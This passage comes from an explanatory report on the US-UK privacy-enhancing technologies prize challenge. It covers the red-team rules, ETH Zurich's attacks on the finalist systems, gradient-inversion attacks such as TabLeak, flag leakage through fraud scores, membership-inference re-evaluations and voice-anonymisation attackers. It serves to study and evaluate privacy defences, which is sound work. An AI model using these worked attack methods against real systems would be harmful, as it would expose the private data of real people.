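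The judges used six criteria, with weights set out in NIST's *Competition Rules* (2022):

| Criterion | Points | What the judges considered |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 35 | How much information could leak, and how clearly the team could demonstrate its guarantees to a regulator or data owner |
| Accuracy | 20 | AUPRC, both in itself and compared with the ordinary model |
| Efficiency and scalability | 20 | Time, memory and network traffic, and performance with more participants |
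| Usability and explainability | 10 | The work needed to put the system into real use |
| Innovation | 10 | Progress beyond existing privacy technology |
| Adaptability | 5 | Possible uses beyond the challenge |

On the American side, seven teams submitted complete entries for the payments task, and the judges sent four of them on to the red teams. Four teams submitted complete entries for the pandemic task, and the judges sent on three.

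All the top teams used differential privacy, and most combined it with cryptography, such as homomorphic encryption or private set intersection, which lets two parties find the records they have in common without revealing the rest. Visa Research's entry, for example, reduced the bank's flag to "normal" or "abnormal". SWIFT calculated two model updates, one for each value, and the bank supplied the true flag. A third party added noise for differential privacy. A joint cryptographic computation then selected the right update without revealing to SWIFT which one it was.

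The models were fairly simple. Two of the three top payments teams used XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, and all three pandemic teams used some form of linear model.

### What the attackers received

Red teams could register until 2 December 2022, and their work had two stages. DrivenData's *Problem Description*, written for the British red teams, lists what they received in each:

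| Stage | Materials |
|---|---|
| Preparation, from 9 December | The papers of all blue teams still competing, sample data for both tasks, and the technical specifications for entries |
| Attack, in February 2023 | The source code and software environment of the assigned systems, all trained models, every message between clients and server during training, the models' predictions, and the evaluation data |

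This is a very high level of access. Few real attackers would have the source code, the model's internals and a complete record of the traffic, let alone the private data itself. The American red teams also had full access to the code and could make both white-box and black-box attacks.

Each red team was assigned at most five systems to attack and did not know which ones until the attack stage began. British teams had three weeks, from 7 to 28 February. Qi gives the American attack period as two and a half weeks, but the official dates were 13 to 28 February, slightly over two weeks.

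For each system, a red team submitted a report of at most four pages. The report had to name the privacy claims tested, the assumptions behind the attack and possible remedies, and give experimental evidence that the attack worked. The team had to supply code that reproduced its results, with a one-page guide. It could add an eight-page appendix, which the judges did not have to read. American teams also had to explain any attacks that failed, since these could support the designers' claims.

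The judges scored each report out of 100, using the same weights in both countries:

- **Effectiveness (40):** how completely the attack broke or tested the system's privacy claims, for instance how much user data it revealed and how accurately.
- **Realism (30):** how plausible the attack was, and how hard it would be to carry out against a system in actual use.
- **Generality (20):** whether it would work on other systems too.
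- **Innovation (10):** how far it improved on known attacks.

In the UK challenge, a red team's final score was the average over all its assigned systems, so one big success could not make up for several weak reports.

### How the attacks affected the ranking

After the attacks, the judges scored the finalists again on the original six criteria. Innovate UK expected the privacy scores to change most. Privacy accounted for 35 of the 100 points, so a system that lost half of its privacy points would drop by at most 17.5 and could make up the difference on accuracy or speed. The governments therefore seem to have overstated the attacks' effect when they announced that the systems' resilience to them "determined the final winners". An attack could do more damage if it led the judges to decide that a system no longer met the minimum privacy standard, because the system could then not score on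 the other criteria.

The small number of finalists further limited the effect of the attacks. Three American teams reached the final of the pandemic task, competing for three prizes. The organisers could have withheld a prize, but all three teams received one, so the attacks can only have affected their ranking.

| Place | US, payments | US, pandemic | UK, both tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
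| 1st | Scarlet Pets (Rutgers), $100,000 | puffle (Carnegie Mellon), $100,000 | University of Cambridge and STARLIT (joint winners) |
| 2nd | PPMLHuskies, $50,000 | MusCAT, $50,000 | – |
| 3rd | ILLIDAN Lab, $25,000 | ZS_RDE_AI, $25,000 | Faculty |
| 4th | – | – | Featurespace |

Puffle is the team of Liu and Smith. STARLIT was a partnership between the company Privitar, University College London and Cardiff University. The British rankings come from UKRI's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenges winners*, but the governments' announcement lists Faculty as second and Featurespace as third. Faculty was the only British winner that had worked on the pandemic task. Visa Research received a $10,000 special prize on the American side.

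ETH SRI, a group from ETH Zurich, won the first prize of $60,000 in the US red-team contest. Entmoot, whose only member was Anthony Cardillo, a doctor, won $40,000, and Blackbird Labs won $20,000. The UK awarded only one red-team prize, £40,000, to the Irish company Trūata, which examined four systems (Jacob, 2023, *Irish tech company Trūata wins first place*).

The American prizes totalled $675,000. Blue teams received $55,000 for papers and $360,000 for working systems, and red teams received $120,000. The remaining $140,000 was for winning blue teams that published their code and a correct proof of differential privacy. NIST's *U.S.-U.K. Privacy-Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenge* page links to the code of six of the seven American blue teams that won prizes for their systems.

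The attacks are much harder to examine. American red teams had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. *The Role of Red Teaming in PETs* (Dekoninck and Dimitrov, 2023), written by two members of the winning team, could therefore describe their general approach but not the details. NIST also did not publish the judges' scores. The public knows who won, but usually not which claims failed or by how much.

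### What the procedure was likely to find and to miss

Attackers had access to the code, so they could look for the kind of programming error that Cebere and colleagues later found in differential privacy libraries. Cardillo concentrated on such errors. He regarded homomorphic encryption and differential privacy as "rock-solid technologies" and traced the logic of all the source code to find places where a team had applied them incorrectly.

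The recorded messages were equally useful for testing input privacy. If a bank's message to SWIFT changed in a recognisable way when an account was frozen, a red team could see the change in the recording. But a real bank sees only the messages it sends or receives, so a red team that used the whole recording still had to show that an attacker in the blue team's threat model could have obtained the same information. The recordings also came from training runs in which everyone followed the rules, so a red team that wanted to test a malicious participant had to change the code and run the training again.

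The deadline made some tests impractical. A team with five targets and two and a half weeks had three and a half days for each. That is enough to exploit a flaw in the exchange of messages, particularly one that can be seen in the blue team's paper, or to run a standard attack prepared over the winter. It is hardly enough for a statistical audit like that of Tramèr and colleagues, which needs at least hundreds of trained models. If one training run took an hour, 1,000 runs would take one machine six weeks. An error that made the noise somewhat too weak could easily have gone undetected unless somebody noticed it in the code. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that a system is secure after three days' work than after three months', although a successful attack is equally convincing in either case. Dekoninck and Dimitrov nevertheless report that their team seriously compromised every system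 it examined.

The red teams also measured their own success. They had the evaluation data while developing their attacks, so their results were open to the selection bias discussed earlier. The judges could rerun the attack code, but the instructions did not include a final test on records the attackers had never seen.

Artificial data made such generous access possible, since no real person could be harmed, but it also removed several risks that a real system would face. According to DrivenData's *U.K. PETs Prize Challenge* pages on the payments task, SWIFT generated its first dataset from simple statistical distributions with none of the properties of real traffic. In December 2022 it supplied a somewhat more realistic version, which the evaluation data resembled. Simple distributions may produce few customers with very unusual habits, who appear in real payment records and tend to be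 the easiest to detect. Red teams also could not link records to voter rolls, as Sweeney did with the Massachusetts medical records, because the people in the data were invented.

The organisers also simplified who knows what. In a forum reply, DrivenData's *Questions about dataset in Data Track A*, they told teams to treat all the transaction data as SWIFT's and as sensitive, while acknowledging that real life may be more complex. A real bank, for example, already knows which payments its own customers have made. In the pandemic data, each resident repeated the same activities at the same times every day, so an attacker who had seen one day of someone's movements would learn nothing new from seeing more. With real people, each further week might reveal a visit to a clinic or a new partner's address.

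## What the ETH Zurich team found when it attacked the finalists

ETH SRI, the team that won the American red-team prize, came from the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab at ETH Zurich. Its seven members had already worked on attacks against federated learning, including ways to recover text and tables from model updates. Their non-disclosure agreement allowed them to describe the results only in general terms, which they did in the blog post by Dekoninck and Dimitrov and in a short summary on Qi's page about the winners. They reported that they could recover the banks' secret account flags in the payments task, and that the systems in the pandemic task were of little use.

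Neither text names the systems or gives figures. Several blue teams have since published their designs, and ETH SRI's members have published attacks of their own. These papers explain how such leaks can happen but do not show which attacks the team used in the contest.

### Looking for mismatches

The team first worked out what each task required: which data had to stay secret, how good the predictions had to be, who the parties were and what they sent each other. It then studied each blue team's assumptions, privacy claims and techniques, on paper and in the code. Most of its ideas for attacks came from a mismatch between two of these elements or an error in one of them. Dekoninck and Dimitrov write that they were surprised by how many systems were flawed because the designers had misunderstood the exact requirements or the interactions between the parties.

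Suppose a blue team proves that no eavesdropper can read a bank's messages to SWIFT. The proof may be correct, but it does not help if the task requires the bank to keep its data secret from SWIFT, which receives and decrypts the messages.

PEFL, a 2021 federated learning system from outside the contest, used homomorphic encryption to protect users' updates. *Comments on "Privacy-Enhanced Federated Learning Against Poisoning Adversaries"* (Schneider, Suresh and Yalame, 2024) shows that one of the participating parties still received every user's complete update in readable form. The obvious repair was not enough because the system had several other flaws.

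After this analysis, ETH SRI ran generic attacks, which work against many systems, and attacks tailored to individual designs. The team reported privacy breaches, poor privacy–utility trade-offs, and conceptual and theoretical flaws, including flaws that had not led to a successful attack. Correcting a flaw could improve a system's performance, but it could also harm privacy. A model that learns badly because of a mistake may reveal little about its training data, and may reveal more once someone fixes the mistake.

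Each report also recommended fixes. If a leak was inherent in the design, the team advised against using the system. Dekoninck and Dimitrov add that a red team should acknowledge when a system works well.

### A generic attack: recovering records from gradients

Dekoninck and Dimitrov think every evaluation should include generic attacks, and they mention TabLeak, an attack their group had developed. TabLeak recovers training records from the updates that clients send in federated learning. These updates are either gradients or weights that the client has changed using gradients. A gradient measures how much the model's error would change if one weight changed slightly.

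With a single record, the attack can be simple division. Take a linear layer, the basic building block of a neural network, with two inputs:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Here x₁ and x₂ are the values in the record, w₁ and w₂ are weights, and b is a constant called the bias. If L is the model's error, the gradients are

∂L/∂w₁ = (∂L/∂z) · x₁,  ∂L/∂w₂ = (∂L/∂z) · x₂,  ∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂z

Each weight's gradient is the bias gradient multiplied by one of the private values. If a client sends weight gradients of 0.6 and 1.0 and a bias gradient of 0.2, the server divides each weight gradient by the bias gradient and gets the private record (3, 5).

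Clients usually average the gradients over a batch of records, and then the division fails. Suppose the batch also contains the record (1, 2), with a bias gradient of 0.4 and therefore weight gradients of 0.4 and 0.8. The averages are 0.5 and 0.9 for the weights and 0.3 for the bias. Dividing the weight averages by the bias average gives about (1.7, 3), which matches neither record.

An attacker can instead search for a batch that would have produced the same update. The attacker makes up some records, calculates their gradients and adjusts the records until these gradients match the real ones as closely as possible. Researchers had used this method to recover images and text. *TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why tables are harder. The search works by small adjustments, but a category such as sex or race cannot change by a small amount. It is also harder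 to tell whether a recovered row is right, because a wrong row looks just as plausible, whereas anyone can see whether a recovered photograph is a face or noise.

TabLeak handles categories by giving every possible value a probability, which the search can adjust gradually. The attacker then picks the most probable value. Because the search can go wrong from an unlucky starting point, the attacker runs it several times, matches up the rows across the results and takes the median for each field.

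The repeated runs also indicate which fields to trust. If nearly all of them agree that a person is 18 years old, the age is probably right. TabLeak measures the agreement on a category with D possible values by its normalised entropy,

H = −(1 / log D) · Σ pₘ log pₘ

where pₘ is the share of runs that produced value m. For a field with two possible values, H is 0 if all runs agree, about 0.72 if they split eight to two, and 1 if they split evenly.

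Vero and colleagues tested the attack on four datasets. These are the shares of fields it recovered correctly from US census data, when the target was a small neural network at the start of its training:

| Records in the batch | TabLeak | Inverting Gradients, an earlier attack | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.2% | 91.1% | 53.9% |
| 32 | 79.3% | 66.6% | 58.0% |
| 128 | 71.4% | 59.5% | 61.2% |

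The random guesses are drawn in proportion to how common each value is in the data, so they are right fairly often. At 128 records, TabLeak is only about ten percentage points better. But in the quarter of fields on which its runs agree most, it is right about 94% of the time, so an attacker would know which results to use. In some of these fields, nearly everyone may have the same value, so random guessing would also do well. Vero and colleagues extrapolate from this result to a breach affecting 65 million American bank customers, a quarter of all adults. That seems unjustified, because the result covers a quarter of the fields, not a quarter of the people.

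Researchers disagree about how dangerous such attacks are in practice. *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (Zhu, Huang and Xie, 2024) tested leading attacks in a realistic federated setting and found that none could effectively recover clients' data, even without any defence. The paper notes that most attacks assume an update from a single training step. TabLeak still recovered 73.7% of fields after 40 steps, compared with 57.7% for guessing, but each client had only 32 records and the attacker already knew the label of each one. In a further test, random noise made the attack no better than guessing and lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. This defence was empirical, because noise gives no DP guarantee without a limit on each record's influence.

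TabLeak's most important limitation for the contest is that it failed on linear models. It recovered 44.5% of fields from batches of 32, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because a linear model's update contains too little information. With 100 inputs, the update has 101 numbers, while the batch has 3,200 unknown values, so many different batches fit the update equally well. All three American finalists in the pandemic task used some form of linear model, and two of the top three payments teams used decision trees, which have no weights of this kind. TabLeak alone therefore probably does not explain ETH SRI's results.

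### How a fraud score can reveal a bank's flag

In the payments task, the team thought any good system had to keep the banks' flags secret. It tried to infer whether each flag was normal or abnormal and, according to its summary on Qi's page, found "highly generalizable attacks with near-perfect accuracy".

This example shows how a flag can leak, but it is not the team's actual attack. Suppose SWIFT's model gives a payment a fraud score of 0.02 if the payee's account is normal and 0.71 if it is abnormal. SWIFT can calculate both scores because the flag is all it doesn't know about the payment. The bank then helps select the correct score using a cryptographic method that hides the flag. But if SWIFT receives 0.71, it knows the account is abnormal.

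Visa Research's design has this problem, as Arora, Beams and colleagues (2023) explain in *Privacy-Preserving Financial Anomaly Detection via Federated Learning & Multi-Party Computation*. The bank selects the result by oblivious transfer, a procedure in which one party offers two messages and the other picks one. The first party does not learn which message the other picked, and the second learns nothing about the message it did not pick. With the scores above, a simplified version works like this:

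1. SWIFT chooses a random number, say 0.50, and subtracts it from both scores, which gives −0.48 and 0.21.
2. The bank picks the second number because the account is abnormal. It receives 0.21, which tells it nothing about the score, since it does not know the random number.
3. The bank sends 0.21 back, and SWIFT adds 0.50 to get 0.71.

If b is 0 for a normal account and 1 for an abnormal one, SWIFT receives

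s = (1 − b) · s₀ + b · s₁

and since it already knows s₀ and s₁, it can solve for the flag:

b = (s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

The cryptography works as intended, so input privacy is intact, but the flag leaks through the output. The leak is smaller if SWIFT receives only a label, "normal" or "anomalous", because it then learns the flag only when a different flag would have changed the label. Arora and colleagues call this leakage "inherent" to the task. Their design hides which of 12 kinds of abnormal status an account has, but cannot always hide that the status is abnormal.

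The bank could add noise to the score before returning it. Arora and colleagues found that the noise could have a standard deviation of at most 0.005 for the system to still outperform a model without any bank data. Noise that small is far too weak to hide the difference between 0.02 and 0.71. Even if the two scores were only 0.02 apart, SWIFT could pick the nearer one and be right about 98% of the time. Arora and colleagues recommend that SWIFT round to the nearer score because this improves its fraud detection, but rounding also amounts to guessing the flag. They also acknowledge that SWIFT could gradually average out the noise as it sees new payments.

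#### Leaks during training

The flag also affects the model's training, so Arora and colleagues tested whether SWIFT could learn the flag that way. They assumed that SWIFT already knew 20% of the flags. SWIFT used these to train five shadow models, learned from them how a correct flag affects a model's predictions, and then guessed the remaining flags. The table gives the results and the AUPRC, the contest's measure of accuracy, for different amounts of noise.

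| Noise added in training | Flags guessed correctly | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.79 |
| Laplace, scale 0.1 | 86% | 0.70 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.2 | 80% | 0.65 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 57% | 0.13 |

A model without the flags had an AUPRC of about 0.60. The test covered only anomalous payments, where always guessing "normal" would be right 82% of the time. Arora and colleagues therefore treat a success rate below 82% as a sign of good protection, but a defence can still leak seriously below that rate. With 100 accounts, 18 of them abnormal, always guessing "normal" gives 82 correct answers but finds no abnormal accounts. An attacker who names 20 accounts as abnormal and is right about nine gives only 80 correct answers, even though they have found half of the abnormal accounts.

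A dishonest SWIFT could do more by changing the payments used in training. The training adds up the updates from about 8,000 payments at a time and adds noise ten times as large as the greatest influence one payment can have. The noise is meant to hide an account that receives about eight of the payments. If SWIFT replaced the payee in all 8,000 with the same account, the flag's effect could be hundreds of times larger than the noise. Arora and colleagues describe this attack and suggest requiring SWIFT to commit to its list of payments before training. The attack does not refute their claim, because their threat model assumes that everyone follows the procedure.

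To save time during training, Visa Research's system asked the banks only about anomalous payments, since normal payments in the contest data never went to abnormal accounts. A bank that knew this rule could apparently conclude from each question about an account that SWIFT had labelled a payment to it as anomalous. Such interactions between parties are easy to overlook when each message is securely encrypted.

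#### Can a designer prevent the leak?

Like Visa Research, Asif, Min and colleagues, the Rutgers team that won the American payments task, found that the flag leaks through the result. Their paper about the system, *U.S.-U.K. PETs Prize Challenge*, includes a section called "Inevitable Information Leakage". It describes an attack in which SWIFT trains a second model without the flags and compares its outputs with those of the shared model. If only the shared model classifies a payment as anomalous, the flag is probably the reason.

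They suggest two remedies. The parties could divide the model between them so that none of them can use it alone, and send each result only to the banks concerned, but this would make payments too slow. Alternatively, the banks could encrypt the flag values, which would hide their exact meaning but not their distribution. Arora and colleagues similarly suggest splitting SWIFT's role with an independent party that does not collude with it.

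*Starlit* (Abadi, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of STARLIT, the British joint winner. Each bank randomly changes some flags before sending them to a third party for training, much like the respondents in the coin-flip survey. Someone who recovers an abnormal flag therefore cannot be certain that the account is abnormal. But this also makes abnormal flags much less reliable for training if abnormal accounts are rare. With the probabilities of the coin-flip survey, a bank with 990 normal and 10 abnormal accounts would report about 248 of the normal accounts as abnormal, along with seven or eight of the abnormal ones.

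Abadi and colleagues also criticise Visa Research for assuming that abnormal accounts never send money. A real bank may let a suspicious customer keep making payments while it watches the account.

Another approach is for banks to send SWIFT an embedding, a list of numbers that a model calculates from the account data. This can still reveal the flag. If the flag is the only input and the calculation has no randomness, all accounts with the same flag have the same embedding, and anyone who knows a few of the flags can work out the rest. Zhang, Drew and colleagues (2023), who came third in the American payments task, recognised such risks in *A Privacy-Preserving Hybrid Federated Learning Framework for Financial Crime Detection* and combined embeddings with noise and encryption. *HybridFL* (2026), another design for detecting financial crime, also shares embeddings but leaves DP and secure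 aggregation to future work.

Whether the leak violates a team's privacy claim depends on what the team claimed. The organisers wanted sensitive data to "remain confidential to the respective data owners across the machine learning lifecycle", in a passage quoted by Asif and colleagues. That lifecycle includes use of the finished model, so a system that reveals flags in its results fails the requirement. But the organisers also wanted SWIFT to use the flags to find more anomalous payments, and it can hardly do so without learning something about them. Arora and colleagues dealt with this conflict by excluding the inherent leakage from their claim. An attacker can therefore recover flags from the results without refuting the claim, but the attack shows that the claim omits something ETH SRI considered essential.

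"Near-perfect accuracy" is also hard to interpret without knowing which accounts the team tested. Only about one payment in 1,000 was anomalous in the data that Arora and colleagues used, and most of those went to normal accounts. Someone who always guessed that the receiving account was normal would be right for roughly 99.98% of payments. Still, the leak in the example above does allow nearly perfect recovery, and it comes from the task rather than from one team's programming error. This would fit the ETH Zurich team's remark that its attacks were highly generalisable.

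### Private systems of little use

For the pandemic task, ETH SRI focused on the privacy–utility trade-off. It reported that the blue teams' systems had little utility and did no better than locally trained models that were more private.

Here, a local model is one that each district trains only on its own residents' data. The district sends nothing to the others or to a server, so there are no updates to intercept, though the finished model can still leak information if the district publishes it. Federated learning exposes more, and the added risk is justified only if it produces a better model than local training.

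The contest data may have made local models unusually strong. The organisers divided 7.7 million residents among at most ten districts, an average of at least 770,000 people in each, which is more than a simple linear model needs. But each district lacked information about its residents' contacts with people from elsewhere, and averaging the weights of several models does not supply it. In the cancer example, a centre with only a few rare-tumour patients has much more to gain from the other centres.

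Dekoninck and Dimitrov explain that some systems they examined were "(relatively) secure" but behaved much like random models, so their security was no surprise. A program that assigns everyone a random infection risk reveals nothing about anybody's health, so every attack on it will fail. In other cases, they found that a simpler version of the blue team's method gave a better balance of privacy and utility.

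If the red team had reported only whether its attacks succeeded, these systems would have looked good. The comparison with local models is more informative, and others can easily repeat it because it needs no new attack. But the team has not published the accuracy of either kind of model, so the size of the difference is unknown. The judges evidently saw some value in the systems, since they awarded all three prizes, though accuracy was worth only 20 of the 100 points.

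### Did the team break every system?

Dekoninck and Dimitrov conclude their post by saying that they "managed to significantly compromise all the systems we evaluated". "Compromise" here seems to include showing that a system was not worth using or that its design was flawed, because in the same post they describe some systems as relatively secure and say that some reports focused on poor utility. The statement does not necessarily mean that they extracted private data from every system.

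The evidence supports only the conclusion that the team found a serious problem in every system it examined, and that in the payments task these problems included the recovery of flags. The number of systems it examined is unknown. The rules allowed each red team at most five, and neither the team nor the organisers have said which ones it received. There is also no figure for how many systems suffered from misunderstood requirements, only the statement that many did.

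Both descriptions come from the winners, including the summary that the organisers published. The judges saw the full reports and the code behind them and ranked the team first, which is some independent support. But the ranking means only that the judges rated its reports above those of the other red teams, and does not confirm each finding. Several blue teams have published their code, so other researchers could test those systems for the same weaknesses, but they could not check the original attacks.

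### The other red teams

Anthony Cardillo of Entmoot searched the source code for programming errors. This method can reveal faults that ETH SRI's comparison of requirements and claims would miss, such as a wrong formula that makes the noise too weak. It would be less likely to reveal the flag leak described above, which occurs even when the code is correct.

Blackbird Labs, which placed third, imitated criminals who want profit rather than prestige. One of its three members works for a financial institution. The team started with the information that each party legitimately receives and looked for "signals and oracles" that would lead back to the private data. An oracle here is any part of a system whose responses reveal information that an attacker should not be able to request.

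The Rutgers design shows where an oracle might occur, though there is no public record that Blackbird Labs attacked it. The banks give SWIFT an encoded list of accounts, and SWIFT cannot check an account against the list until a bank encodes the account's details. If the bank encoded whatever SWIFT sent, a dishonest SWIFT employee could invent payments to accounts of interest and learn the accounts' status from the replies. The bank could prevent this by checking that each payment is real. Asif and colleagues assume that SWIFT follows the procedure, so their privacy claim does not cover this attack.

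Trūata, which won the British prize, has revealed the least. Mastercard and IBM founded the company in 2018 (Mc Gowran, 2023, *Irish data firm Truata wins international privacy tech challenge*). It analysed the code and output of four systems and simulated attacks on them. In its press release, Trūata (2023) reports "several areas of potential weakness", a much weaker statement than ETH SRI's, and does not say whether any attack recovered private data. Trūata also uses the release to promote Calibrate, its risk-assessment software, which the company used to measure the sources of risk in the original datasets. Such a measurement can identify the records that most need protection, but an attack on the finished system is still necessary to find out whether those records are protected.

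## Why defenders and attackers reach different results

The systems that ETH SRI attacked had already passed several checks. Their designers had defended them in writing, and the judges had chosen them as finalists. The red team still reported a serious problem in every system it examined. Skill may explain part of this difference, but so may the designers' position, since they were testing a defence that they wanted to succeed. The argument runs as follows:

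1. The designers of a defence benefit if it looks good. Dekoninck and Dimitrov give this as a reason why a red team can judge a system more objectively.
2. The designers usually choose the attack, the measure of success and the rival method for comparison.
3. A weak attack on a bad defence can produce the same low score as a strong attack on a good one.
4. Designers' own tests therefore tend to understate leakage.

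Even honest designers are more likely to find the mistakes that make their defence look bad than those that make it look good. If a designer's first attack identifies 20% of the members, the designer will look for the cause and improve the defence. If the attack identifies only 1%, the designer may publish the result, although a bug in the attack could also explain it.

This is only a tendency. Designers know their own system best and can attack it well if they try. Arora and colleagues, for example, reported that an attacker could guess 93% of the account flags when their system trained without noise. Outsiders also have reasons to want a high score. Researchers could test the argument by attacking published defences again with more effort and seeing how much the results change.

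### Five defences tested again

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) rebuilt five empirical defences and tested them on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. Four of the defences came from peer-reviewed work on privacy. The fifth, self-supervised learning, is a general training method that they included because standard attacks do not suit it. They tuned each defence to give as much privacy as possible while the model still classified at least 88% of test images correctly.

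They started from LiRA, a leading membership inference attack. The attacker trains many shadow models, some with the target image and some without it, and records how confidently each one classifies the image. Suppose the models trained on the image typically give it a score of 6 and the others a score of 2. If the model under attack gives it 5.5, the image was probably in the training data. Comparing an image's score with the typical scores for that image works better than using one threshold for all images, because some images are harder to learn than others.

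Aerni and colleagues then changed three parts of the usual evaluation.

The evaluators adapted the attack to the defence where LiRA seemed unsuitable. HAMP, one of the five defences, replaces the model's confidence values with random ones that keep the classes in the same order. LiRA relies on those values, so it identified only 2.1% of training-set members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The adapted attack did not use confidence values. It flipped and shifted each image in 18 ways and checked whether the model still classified it correctly, which models do more reliably for images they were trained on. This attack identified nearly three times as many members at the same false positive rate.

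They measured the risk to the most vulnerable images instead of the average image. To show the difference, they used 20,000 models trained without any defence on random halves of CIFAR-10. Across all images, LiRA had a TPR of about 4% at an FPR of 0.1%. For the most vulnerable image, the TPR was 99.9%. The images at greatest risk were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land.

Training 20,000 models for every defence would take far too much computation, so Aerni and colleagues planted 500 "canaries", records chosen to resemble the most vulnerable ones. They trained 64 models per defence and included each canary in the training data of half of them. This produced 16,000 guesses about non-members, enough to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or 16 false positives.

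The best canaries depended on the defence:

| Defence | How it is meant to protect training images | Most effective canaries | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Hides the model's true confidence | Mislabelled images | About 30% or more |
| RelaxLoss | Stops the model from fitting its training data too closely | Mislabelled images | About 30% or more |
| Data-free distillation | Trains the final model only on synthetic images | Mislabelled images | 72% |
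| SELENA | Trains the final model on predictions by models that had not seen the image | Mislabelled images with a duplicate | 53% |
| Self-supervised learning | Learns most of what it knows without labels | Images from a different collection | Up to 65% |

SELENA shows how a correct proof can miss a leak. Its designers split the training data among several "teacher" models. For each image, the final model learns only from teachers that were not trained on that image, and the designers proved that querying the model on an image does not reveal whether that image was in the training data. But suppose the data contains two nearly identical pictures of a cat, one of them mislabelled "truck". A teacher trained on the mislabelled picture but not the other will probably call the other one a truck too, and the final model learns the error. The designers had considered such pairs unlikely in practice,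 but Aerni and colleagues found examples in CIFAR-10. Their attack was nearly perfect when the duplicate was always present, but less successful in their main test, where it was present only half the time.

None of the five original evaluations included a version of DP-SGD with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. DP-SGD looked poor because the evaluators set it to give a moderately strong formal guarantee, while the rival methods gave none. Aerni and colleagues instead tuned DP-SGD for accuracy and treated it as another empirical defence. One version reached 88% accuracy with ε above 3,000, and another reached 91% with ε above 100 million. The first leaked about a tenth as much as HAMP, the most private of the five defences, and was slightly more accurate. Attacks on defences about as accurate as the second version had a true-positive rate at least 5.5 times as high. Data-free distillation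 and SELENA were slightly more accurate, at 92–93%, but leaked much more. DP-SGD also failed to protect the most vulnerable images when tuned to about 92% accuracy.

The original style of evaluation understated leakage by about a factor of ten. It also ranked the defences incorrectly. Data-free distillation looked the most private on average but was the second least private for the most vulnerable images.

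These results support the argument about self-testing, but the factor of ten combines two effects. The adapted attack on HAMP accounts for a factor of three, and most of the remaining increase comes from measuring a different group of records. A designer who reported the average risk may have measured it correctly, but readers would be wrong to take it as a promise to each individual. Average measures were common throughout the field, so convention may explain the designers' choice just as well as self-interest.

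Aerni and colleagues also made choices that could affect their results. They tested only CIFAR-10, and their canaries for self-supervised learning came from outside it, so the 65% may exaggerate the risk to images that naturally occur in the dataset. But they do not claim their attacks are the best possible, and a better one would raise the figures.

### Anonymised voices and informed attackers

The VoicePrivacy contests provide a comparison on different data, and their organisers choose the attack. Since 2020, teams have built systems that make a recording sound like another speaker while keeping the words. The attacker has recordings of a known person and must decide whether an anonymised recording is of that person.

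The contests measure privacy by the equal error rate (EER). An attacker sets a threshold for accepting a pair of recordings as a match. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the share of true matches the attacker rejects equals the share of false matches it accepts. At an EER of 25%, for example, the attacker accepts 75% of true matches (the true positive rate, or TPR) and 25% of false ones (the false positive rate, or FPR). Guessing gives an EER of 50%, so a higher EER means better privacy.

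Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge*, compare three attackers, who differ in what they know and do:

| Attacker | Recordings of the known person | Speaker-recognition model trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Original | Original speech |
| Lazy-informed | Anonymised with the same system | Original speech |
| Semi-informed | Anonymised with the same system | Anonymised speech |

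The ignorant attacker does not know that the voice has been changed. Against this attacker, a system called K2 had an EER above 50%, which looks like perfect protection. Against the lazy-informed attacker, its EER fell to 3.75%, barely above the 3.29% for speech with no protection. K2 had picked its new voices from the speakers in the test data instead of from a large outside collection, and its disguised speakers remained easy to tell apart. An attacker who disguised the known person's recordings in the same way could therefore match them to the disguised speech.

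No other system's EER fell so far, but every system did worse against the lazy-informed attacker, and the best had an EER of about 38%. The organisers' own main system had shown the same weakness before the contest. *Introducing the VoicePrivacy Initiative* (2020) reports that its EER was 47–58% with original recordings of the known person and 26–37% with anonymised ones. After the contest, the organisers tried the semi-informed attacker on six systems, and every system's EER fell further.

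Five systems beat the organisers' main system against the ignorant attacker, and four others beat it against the lazy-informed attacker. A designer who was free to choose the attacker could therefore have changed which system won. A demonstration to human listeners would not have revealed the problem either. Forty-seven native English speakers compared recordings, and their ratings suggested that all the systems disguised the speaker well.

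From 2022 the contest used only the semi-informed attacker. *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) calls this attack model "the strongest known to date". Each team trained the attacking model on its own anonymised speech, using the organisers' scripts. The shared scripts prevented teams from choosing a weak attack, but every team knew in advance which attack its system had to resist.

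The organisers then held a contest to attack seven of the 2024 systems, three of their own and four from participants. Eleven teams submitted results. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best attacks lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 25–44% of its previous value. One team had the best attack on six of the seven systems. It took a speaker-recognition model that others had trained on a large amount of speech and adapted it to the anonymised recordings.

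These attackers fitted the 2024 threat model, so the improvement came from better methods, not from more knowledge about the target. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* that the 2024 contest sorted systems into privacy classes with minimum EERs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. A drop of 7 to 18 points could move a system down by one or two classes.

The organisers concluded that the earlier results had overestimated the protection, but that the best systems still gave moderate protection, with an EER above 25%. The risk to a speaker depends on the attacker's aim. The test data contains 997 pairs of recordings from the same speaker and 20,653 from different speakers. At an EER of 25%, an attacker would find about 748 of the true matches along with about 5,160 false ones, so only one in eight claimed matches would be right. Like the averages that Aerni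 and colleagues criticise, the EER does not show whether the attacker could identify a few speakers with near certainty.

### Choosing ε above 500

When a challenge scores privacy together with accuracy and other qualities, designers can also accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for a more useful model. The Carnegie Mellon team that won the American pandemic task had a complete method for giving a formal guarantee, but for the contest it set ε above 500 and relied on the noise as an empirical defence.

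Liu and Smith explain that the protection's real strength depends on the data, the model, the actual threats and the desired balance between privacy and usefulness. They preferred simple linear models partly because these have little capacity to memorise individuals. The task was also difficult for differential privacy.

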